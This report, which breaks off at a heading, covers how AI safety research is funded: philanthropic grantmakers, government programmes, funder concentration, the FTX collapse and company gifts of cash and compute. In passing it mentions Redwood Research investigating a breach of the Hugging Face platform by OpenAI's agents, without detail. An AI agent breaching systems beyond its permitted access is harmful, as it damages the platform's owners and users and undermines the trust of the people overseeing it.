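# Sustainability of funding for AI safety research: government grants, corporate priorities and staff turnover

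## How AI safety research is paid for

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves) and related policy work. Nearly all of the funding comes from governments, the companies that build the leading AI models, and a small number of wealthy donors.

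AI safety researchers work in four kinds of organization. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR run experiments and test models. University groups publish research and train doctoral students. Government safety institutes test advanced AI systems and study their risks; the best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in 2026. Outside research means safety work done outside the companies building the leading models, by universities, nonprofits and small firms.

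### From payer to researcher

Donors usually fund researchers through a grantmaker. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The staff of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, look for work worth supporting and recommend grants. Recipients spend the money on salaries, rent and the computing power needed to train, run and study AI models. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

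This funding can end if Moskovitz and Tuna change their priorities or lose the fortune it comes from. Coefficient's staff can reject a project or decline to renew its grant. Redwood's managers can move the money to other work if the grant's terms allow it.

Some private funding goes through more stages of approval than this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also from Moskovitz. Part-time evaluators recommend grants, a separate company runs the process, and the two funders make the final decisions. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's grantmakers, reports that in the 2026 round the company did not forward some applications that the evaluators had recommended. It also reports that on 3 October, three days after publishing its results, SFF withdrew one recommendation because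 of public statements by the recipient. That person had already been sent a smaller, faster grant but did not receive the rest of the money.

Public money starts with an appropriation, a legislature's decision to give an agency a sum to spend, usually for one year. In the US, Congress passes it, the president signs it, and an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) turns part of it into a call for proposals. One current example is AI Forge, which the NSF and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) run with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its second cycle offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for one year of work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Officials choose among the proposals, and the award goes to the university, which keeps a share for overheads before the professor can hire anyone.

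A professor whose research depends on a federal grant has almost no control over the decisions that can disrupt the work. Congress can shrink the appropriation or pass it late, and the executive branch can slow the spending. The agency can drop the programme or end an award early, and the university can freeze hiring.

Money reaches a safety institute more directly, going from the legislature through a ministry or department to the institute's own payroll. Some of it is then passed on as grants to outside projects. UK AISI has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It also runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences (a foundation), Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A university group with an award from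 that pool may be using public, philanthropic and corporate money at once, and would have trouble identifying which of the three funds its postdoc.

AI companies pay for their own safety research with money from customers and investors, not grants. Executives divide the money among teams and give the safety team a number of positions and a share of the compute. They can move the staff or chips to other work at any time without an outside funder's approval, and there is no published award from which outsiders could learn what the team was supposed to have.

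### What a grant promises

A restricted grant pays for one project, while a general support grant lets the recipient spend on anything within its mission, including accountants, rent and research that was unplanned when the grant began. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and gives them small grants, received $25.6 million of general support from Coefficient in 2025, spread over three years. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists two smaller twelve-month grants, one of $300,000 in 2025 for a series of international dialogues between scientists and one of $150,000 in 2026 as core support for the same dialogues.

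The distinction between restricted and unrestricted funding matters most when another funder withdraws. An organisation can have plenty of money in the bank and still be unable to pay half its staff, because that money can only be spent on a project they do not work on.

Money pledged to AI safety research may not be available to spend yet. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. According to Manifund, the trade publication Inside Philanthropy reported in late September 2026 that the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. The amount paid out is less than one percent of the pledge, though the rest may well follow.

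The gap between money promised and money paid is much narrower for small, routine grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made grants mostly to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026, recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million, according to *April 2023*, its payout report for those months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). By contrast, the Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that this funding seems never to have materialised. The foundation's website no longer mentions it.

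How long an organisation can wait for late or missing money depends on its runway:

runway in months = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly assured income)

A hypothetical nonprofit with $1.2 million that it is free to spend, costs of $200,000 a month and a grant of $100,000 a month could operate for twelve months. It would last six months if the grant ended, but only four if the grant continued and the nonprofit doubled its spending. (The formula gives no limit where assured income covers all spending, because the reserves are not shrinking.) Such rapid growth is common at the moment. BlueDot, for example, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year.

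Funder concentration is the degree to which a field or an organisation depends on one or a few funders. It matters because even assured income is only as secure as the funders who provide it. Coefficient made roughly 72%, by value, of the 2025 grants that Manifund lists. Counting funders separately probably understates this concentration, because their wealth can fall at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI, in addition to the more obvious exposure of AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. If AI company valuations crashed, an organisation with grants from all four sources might be almost as vulnerable as if it had a single funder.

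### How much money and how many people

The most recent estimate of private giving comes from Manifund. The figures in its table of thirteen grantmakers add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. In 2023, three of the main grantmakers of the time (Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF) together gave about $80 million to AI safety.

The 2025 total is more reliable than the 2026 one because it is based mostly on published grants, while the 2026 total is based mostly on plans, some of which cover more than AI safety. More than half of the 2026 total is the $1 billion that Coefficient is allocating to catastrophic risks, a wider category. Another $200 million is a target that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, gave on a hiring page it has since taken down. The total also includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also funds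 animal welfare, but that figure is an upper limit. The true figure for 2026 could easily be several hundred million dollars lower, although unpublished grants would raise it. Even at $1.85 billion, private giving would be less than 0.2% of the $1 trillion of AI-related investment that Goldman Sachs projects worldwide for 2026.

Both totals exclude the safety teams inside AI companies and most government spending. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Only a small part of either sum went to safety.

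*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the latest headcount with public totals. It estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in all, up from about 400 in 2022. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of work.) It estimates that technical staff grow by 21% a year. It gives no percentage rate for the others because their growth from 2010 to 2025 was close to linear, though it sped up around 2023. If the whole field had grown at the technical rate for another year, it would have reached about 1,330 full-time equivalents by the autumn of 2026, though this extrapolation may be too low given how much more money came in. Training fellowships alone may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but nobody knows how many of them will find a job in the field.

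The count of 1,100 covers only people at organisations that work openly on AI safety. Its author roughly estimated the number at each organisation by searching with an AI tool and then looking at websites. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that the count gave his group 10 technical staff where he would have said 18, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said the count there was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the risks in question. One version of the technical table lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

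MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, commissioned a newer count in the spring of 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by the contractor who gathered the data, describes the difficulties but leaves the totals for MATS to publish. For the companies, there is little evidence beyond outsiders' guesses. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people working on safety there might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The 2025 analysis estimates 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

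### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of AI safety funding differ mostly because people count different things. Three figures for Coefficient's 2025 funding, for example, are all correct. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second fund for global catastrophic risks.

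Organisations with several purposes make AI safety funding and staff harder to count. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* cites Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in biosecurity, climate, global health and AI. Perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort goes to AI risk, so anyone counting AI safety staff has to decide whether to include, say, a fifth of its office manager's time. Large databases require thousands of such decisions, which are made quickly. Manifund runs Trace, a database of $3.5 billion in grants going back to 2007. AI does most of the sorting by cause, and Trace's makers warn that the labels may be wrong.

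Double counting is the best-known problem but probably one of the smaller ones. When Coefficient pays BlueDot and BlueDot pays a student, the same dollar can appear in two rows. Even if all the money expected in 2026 from the four grantmakers most likely to pass on other funders' money (BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund) were already counted elsewhere in the table, the overlap would be $68 million, less than 4% of the total. Overlap among people is harder to sort out. The contractor for MATS kept finding the same people in senior roles at several organisations, and learned that they were often funders who had taken advisory or leadership positions at organisations they supported.

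Unpublished grants matter much more. By 1 November 2026, Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year from the two funds. Manifund names three grants missing from the lists: $160 million to Resolution, a research organisation; more than $70 million to Redwood over two years; and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. These total about $240 million, so the lists omitted nearly half of the publicly known funding. Other gaps are deliberate, as in the LTFF's report for 2022 and early 2023, where 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked for no public write-up. Trace fills such gaps with guesses, labelled as guesses. It estimates $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a fast-moving pooled fund, but can itemise only 9% of that amount.

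Timing alone may also explain the two figures for the Redwood grant. Stan reports $36 million and Manifund reports more than $70 million over two years, so the smaller number may be one year's share of the larger. Databases often record a whole multi-year grant in the year it is awarded, so a funder that pays out steadily can appear to double its giving one year and stop funding the field the next.

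Donations in kind do not fit the tables. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed compute that it values at $250 million, over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this commitment out of the totals. The compute could be worth more than cash to a group short of computing power, but it can't be used to pay salaries.

Company spending is the largest gap in the funding data, because no company reports it in a form that outsiders could add up. Outsiders usually estimate it by guessing the size of each safety team, multiplying by a typical salary, and doubling the result to cover offices, benefits and compute. For 2023, this method gave about $32 million for four companies, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate depends entirely on the guessed team sizes, and doubling is surely too low for a team that runs large experiments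 on the newest models.

### One-year money and longer work

A doctorate typically takes four years in the UK and often five or six in the US, but funding for AI safety research usually covers shorter periods. Government appropriations, AI Forge's awards and each of the Packard grants last one year. BlueDot's seed grants for new projects run for six to twelve months. A joint call on multi-agent safety from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, which closed in August 2026, offers one to two years of funding. BlueDot itself received three years of general support, which is generous by comparison. Longer commitments are rare. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million through the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, but that period applies to the whole fund, and a single grantee may get much less time.

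A student on one-year grants has to win three renewals to finish a four-year doctorate. If each renewal had an independent four-in-five chance, the student would win all three about half the time. Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its open calls for training programmes and similar work, so a recipient with a one-year grant must reapply by the ninth month to avoid a gap, often before there are results to show. Funders also run late. Schmidt Sciences had planned to decide on two of its 2026 calls by the summer, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from either.

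*A Genealogy of AI Safety* follows 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, using 323 documented events, and finds that funding and research attention rarely rise and fall together; one tends to trail the other by years. One person assembled the data, so the exact lags should be treated with some caution, but individual histories fit the pattern. Timaeus, an interpretability group, began with $143,000 in August 2023 from four people to whom Manifund had given budgets for making grants. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million almost three years after that first grant. Manifund tells this story in *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal. It chose the example because it went well, and would not have included a group that ran out of money in its second year.

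Even funders that aim to support people through a whole degree review their plans more often than that. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that offers a PhD fellowship in AI safety, is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme.

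## Private foundations and dependence on a few donors

A pause in grants from Coefficient Giving would affect most of the privately funded AI safety research outside the AI companies, because no other grantmaker gives even a third as much. By comparison, when the Future of Life Institute pauses its fellowship, a few prospective doctoral students have to look for other funding.

### How Coefficient Giving decides

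Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the great bulk of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014, according to Stan. Coefficient has been recruiting other donors. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these donors gave over $200 million through it in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount. The total for all causes was over $1 billion, so donors other than Good Ventures supplied perhaps a fifth of it, though their share of the AI safety money could be quite different.

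Most grants start with Coefficient's own research rather than with an application. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused teams. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a junior placement on one of those teams, grantmakers investigate proposals and write up their findings. They also look for work that nobody is doing, interview outside experts, judge how important, tractable and neglected the problem is, and then try to persuade someone to do the work.

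Coefficient also invites proposals. In early 2025 its technical safety team published a list of research directions it wanted to fund, and changed its approval process for that call to move faster. The team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute twelve days after the first conversation. That is too little time to test a plan of that size thoroughly, so the decision presumably depended a good deal on Tsimerman's standing as a Fields medallist.

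Renewals depend on a grantmaker's recommendation too. In 2026 Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch over the previous four years, and more than two and a half times as much per year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. To keep the people it is hiring, it will need another renewal of about this size in three years, or as much funding from other donors.

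The totals have grown just as fast. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Berger expects Coefficient to give away about $2 billion in 2026, Stan reports, and roughly half of that is for global health charities. The other half has to cover biosecurity and farm animal welfare as well as AI, so Coefficient will probably pay some of the over $1 billion for AI after 2026.

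Coefficient Giving is hurrying for two reasons. Its leaders think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within the next few years. They also expect many new donors, and want organisations to be ready to spend the new money well. Hiring and planning take time, so they consider a dollar today more useful to a grantee than a dollar in two years.

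Either expectation could turn out wrong, and by then grantees would have larger payrolls. Coefficient's plans have already changed a lot within a year. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time starting new organisations, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient could presumably scale back its plans just as quickly.

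Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. With $1 billion to commit, the 43 people on its AI teams would each be responsible for about $23 million on average. Hiring is difficult because some candidates could earn millions a year doing safety work at an AI company. Three of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025. Smaller funders can depend on a single person. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety funding at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and the Schmidt website still listed no successor in November. Schmidt Sciences has also had delays in awarding grants, though nobody has said the vacancy caused them.

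### How concentrated the funding is

Economists measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share of sales and adding up the squares. The same sum works for funders:

concentration = (share of funder 1)² + (share of funder 2)² + … + (share of funder n)²

With a single funder, the result is 1, and with ten equal funders, it is 0.1. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. The table applies this to the grantmakers in Manifund's bulletin.

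| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share squared | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 0.522 | 1,000 | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 0.011 | 200 | 0.012 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 0.004 | 64 | 0.001 |
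| All others (each squared separately) | 32 | 0.001 | 138 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | **566** | **0.54** | **1,852** | **0.33** |

The result is 0.54 for 2025, equivalent to about two equal funders, and 0.33 for 2026, or about three. Coefficient accounts for nearly all of the result in both years, so small errors elsewhere in the table matter little. For instance, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that only about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI that year, but correcting the fund's row would hardly change the result.

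The improvement depends on grantmakers carrying out their plans for 2026. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis each gave half of what Manifund expects, and everyone else gave the full amount, concentration would be 0.45.

The table also counts grantmakers separately when they share a donor. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million, or 46%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors coordinate their grants, expected at its launch to receive about $5 million from him for its first round. Adding both amounts to Coefficient's row and counting all of Coefficient's money as Moskovitz and Tuna's raises the 2026 figure to 0.35, but this overstates their share. If other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient's AI money, as they did of its overall giving in 2025, the figure would be about 0.25. Those other donors still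 rely on Coefficient's staff to choose the grants, so their money does little to help a researcher whom Coefficient has turned down.

The change from 0.33 to 0.35 understates the effect on the Survival and Flourishing Fund itself. Before Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, joined the fund, applicants could go there for Tallinn's money instead. Now Moskovitz provides nearly half of the money in the main round. His grants there go through different evaluators, which gives applicants a second opinion but leaves them exposed to the same person's wealth and priorities.

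### The FTX collapse

The concentration formula doesn't account for how likely each funder is to fail, which was the problem in 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched its Future Fund in February of that year and hoped to give away at least $100 million across several causes in the fund's first year. By August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety, including $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine at Cornell. As measured by the formula, the field had become less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

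The staff of FTX's Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because the fund had promised them money.

Grantees that had already received FTX money could also lose it. US bankruptcy law lets those winding up an insolvent company try to recover some of its earlier payments, and payments made in the three months before the filing were especially vulnerable. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a $1.25 million grant, saying that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received. Effective Ventures, a charity that also housed projects outside AI safety, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, all it had received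 from FTX that year. An organisation in this position can't rely on the money in its account to fund future work, because it may have to return it.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of up to $10,000. The main source of replacement funding was therefore Open Philanthropy, on which the field had relied before FTX arrived. But Open Philanthropy was short of money relative to its plans, and it paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much to raise its standards.

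### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

A funder can also withdraw while it has plenty of money. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, including digital minds (whether AI systems could be conscious, and how people should treat them if so) and the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates. It also ended support for some organisations close to the rationalist community, the network of writers and researchers in which much early AI safety work began. Coefficient's staff had been recommending grants in these areas. Moskovitz explained online that controversial grants took up his and Tuna's attention and hurt their reputations, as well as costing money.

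Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, was among those affected. In late 2024 it asked the public for about $3 million to stay open through 2025. Other funders have taken on some of the abandoned topics. Manifund reports that Macroscopic includes AI welfare among its priorities and that Longview has a private fund for digital minds, although the fund no longer has a working page on Longview's website.

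Yearly totals don't show any of this, because Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled the year after. The decision hurt people whose subject or reputation had become a burden to the donors, and better research could not have prevented it. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes how donors have adapted. Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to support good projects that it won't fund and leave its own grantees to it. This works as long as such donors exist and have enough money. Oddly, Moskovitz is now one of them, since Lightcone Commons is a project of Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure.

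### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. It had been one of the few places where individual researchers could apply for funding at any time without an introduction. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explains that the team had other work that seemed more valuable and many other funders had entered the field since 2017. There was also friction with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, because some of the grants the manager most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related projects, created legal or reputational risks for the host. Over time, the manager began to avoid considering these grants.

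The fund had shrunk well before it closed. Its giving fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, and the number of grants fell from at least 100 a year to 20. It was also less independent than it appeared, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of its income in 2022 and later hired its chair. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that the chair would step down from the fund as part of an effort to separate the two organisations.

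The managers took some care over the closure, forwarding applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants had given permission, so most people did not have to reapply. About $2.8 million is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor intends to make fast, early grants and to tolerate failure. By 1 November, none of its grants were public, and its application form included a warning of longer waits than usual.

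Small donors lost a familiar fund. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can explains that its favourable evaluation of the old fund does not automatically apply to a new team with a different scope. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

BlueDot has more than replaced the lost money for researchers seeking small grants, awarding about $9 million by November 2026, nearly all of it this year. In September, Coefficient transferred its own programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to run it. An earlier general support grant from Coefficient makes up over a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. BlueDot's grantmaking is larger than the LTFF's ever was, but it depends heavily on the same donor.

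### The disputed round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF tries to avoid handing all decisions to one set of staff. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant they support, showing the value of additional money at each level of funding. The funders then choose how much weight to give each evaluator. Software uses the curves to divide the budget, sending each successive dollar to the applicant for whom it is worth most.

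This process came under strain in 2026, when the fund had about 200 proposals to evaluate, up from about 120 in 2025. Evaluators expected to spend 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per proposal if none of that time goes to meetings or interviews. *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that its author read no application in full, and it reports that some evaluators' curves did not match their own opinions. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Applications closed on 22 April and results came out on 30 September, by which time an applicant's plans and finances might have changed.

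Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the fund, replied that evaluators only had to form opinions on 50 proposals. He also pointed to over $8 million in faster "speculation grants" that the fund had approved in April and May. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications in four rounds, considers the specific criticisms valid. He writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, though he still views the fund positively overall.

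The more serious dispute was about who could block a grant. The company asked nine outside organisations for confidential opinions on 30 to 35 proposals, and first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company calls this a miscommunication, for which Ashkie takes responsibility. It says that it alone decides which recommended grants to refuse, and that it does not want to support people who spread messages advocating violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

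A company may reasonably refuse to arrange a grant that it thinks harmful, but the way this one collected advice is a problem. It chose the panel from organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and five of the nine members have not agreed to be named, so a refused applicant could not know whether a rival had spoken against it. The company tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its own staff and the funders can see who gave them.

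The fund recommended $63 million for the round, far above its published estimate of $14–28 million. Half of the total came through a track on which it had expected to spend $2–4 million. Applicants mostly did better than they could have hoped in April, but they could hardly have planned for it.

### One expert funder or several

SFF's difficulties are a good argument for a large professional grantmaker. Coefficient can approve a grant in days, fund a whole organisation for years, and keep the same person in contact with a grantee. Its early record is also impressive. It gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, at a time when few other philanthropists took AI risk seriously. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger chose this example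 for a letter about Coefficient's achievements, so it says little about how its average early grant turned out.)

A single funder can also act where many small ones would wait for each other. It can see which parts of the field have no money and fund them, and its grantees spend less time writing applications. Berger argues that philanthropy is a natural source of money for AI safeguards, because governments move slowly and AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face breach, and a government programme probably could not have set up and funded a group like Redwood in time.

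The same features make mistakes more damaging, because when one team chooses most of the grants, its blind spots become those of the field. Mowshowitz expects large regranting organisations in general to become bureaucratic, prefer safe choices and make correlated mistakes. Berger sees a related danger in the "strategic funder" who believes he has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. This danger has probably grown in 2026, since Coefficient now publishes a list of organisations it would like founders to start and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

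It is hard to establish whether this has narrowed the research. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding reward AI safety researchers for choosing unambitious problems. A researcher posting as Buck replied that some ambitious work had been a poor use of people's time, giving the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks as an example. On that view, funders are right to steer people away from such projects. Braun does not blame any particular funder, and a field with twenty funders might still prefer unambitious projects if all of them wanted results within a year. The events of 2024 are better evidence, because a decision by two donors cut off funding for whole subjects at once.

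It is even harder to tell whether dependence silences critics, since people who keep quiet leave no record. One SFF evaluator commented that the fund had suggested waiting until September before writing about the issue that most concerned the evaluator. Another reader thought *SFF is very suboptimal* should perhaps have been a private note. But the criticism was published, a fellow evaluator endorsed it publicly, and the fund's administrator answered it in detail. Speech can still cost a researcher money. SFF withdrew a grant in October over the recipient's public statements, though it objected to them as contrary to its values and did not describe them as criticism of itself. Criticising Coefficient would be riskier for most researchers because they would have fewer other funders to turn to.

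Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, which could create a conflict of interest if their policy grants raised the value of their shares. To avoid this, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. This practice doesn't cover Moskovitz's personal investments.

On balance, an expert funder is well suited to choosing and building organisations, but that is a weak reason to have only one. A second large funder would probably duplicate some work and make some worse grants. But it would also give researchers another place to apply after a rejection, which matters a good deal when one donor's change of mind can end a subject's funding.

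Lightcone Commons partly addresses this. According to *Lightcone Commons*, donors can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money, and can bring in their own evaluators. The platform's organizers expect the first round to distribute about $45 million. But Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the donors, and the evaluators include Habryka, who helped run the LTFF, and Mowshowitz, so applicants may well face people who have already turned them down.

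## Money from AI companies and their shareholders for outside research

The AI industry is the most likely alternative to Coefficient for researchers seeking funding. AI companies have so far given outside researchers small amounts of cash, and a few provide computing power or access to their models. Company founders and employees, along with OpenAI's foundation, also own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have promised to give much of that wealth away. The shares could eventually pay for far more than Coefficient does now, but nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

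### Gifts of cash

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the industry association Frontier Model Forum, helped to start the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn also contributed, according to *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum's page about it. At first, the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently of the companies, as the Forum said in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* in April 2024.

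Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum named more grantees that December, but Manifund has found no new ones since and thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research.

The fund outlasted its administrator, and an association of AI companies now manages it, so the grants are no longer separate from the companies whose products they are meant to study. This change may not have affected any decisions. The fund was also never large, and Coefficient is on course to commit about as much every four days this year.

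OpenAI instead gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million run by UK AISI. Experts had already reviewed the proposals, so OpenAI's money, about a fifth of the total, let UK AISI fund more of them. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift does not influence the selection. Once the money is paid, a later change of mind at OpenAI would have little effect on grantees in that round. But OpenAI promised only this one gift, and its executives would have to decide again before the next round.

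Smaller companies have started to give too. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts to help train their models, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. It pays the money to researchers' institutions and provides some of the support as time with its experts. Small startups can apply unless they sell AI training data, which excludes Mercor's competitors.

Anthropic's largest recent gifts are for purposes other than AI safety research. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Each of these gifts is several times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

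### Compute and access to models

Nvidia's pledge to UK research is much larger than any of the cash gifts to outside safety research, but it is hard to value. The company will provide computing capacity through UK cloud partners and will not pay grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are among the expected users. When Nvidia announced the pledge, it had not said how it would divide the capacity among laboratories, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

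The headline figure works out at $50 million a year, but its worth to researchers depends on whether Nvidia provides a fixed number of chip-hours or a fixed dollar value of computing each year. If Nvidia provided the same number of chip-hours every year and their market price fell by 20% a year, hours worth $50 million in the first year would be worth only about $20 million in the fifth. If Nvidia instead provided $50 million of computing at each year's prices, researchers would get more of it every year as prices fell.

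Five years is a long commitment in this field, and a company's circumstances can change in that time. Nvidia went through turmoil in the autumn of 2026 and reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive less than six weeks after announcing the pledge. There is no sign that the turmoil affected the UK researchers.

Access to unreleased models is even more valuable to some groups, because they cannot buy it elsewhere. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, which give assessors some protection while they take part. But OpenAI decides whom to admit, and an assessor that lost access could not replace it by applying to another funder.

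### The OpenAI Foundation

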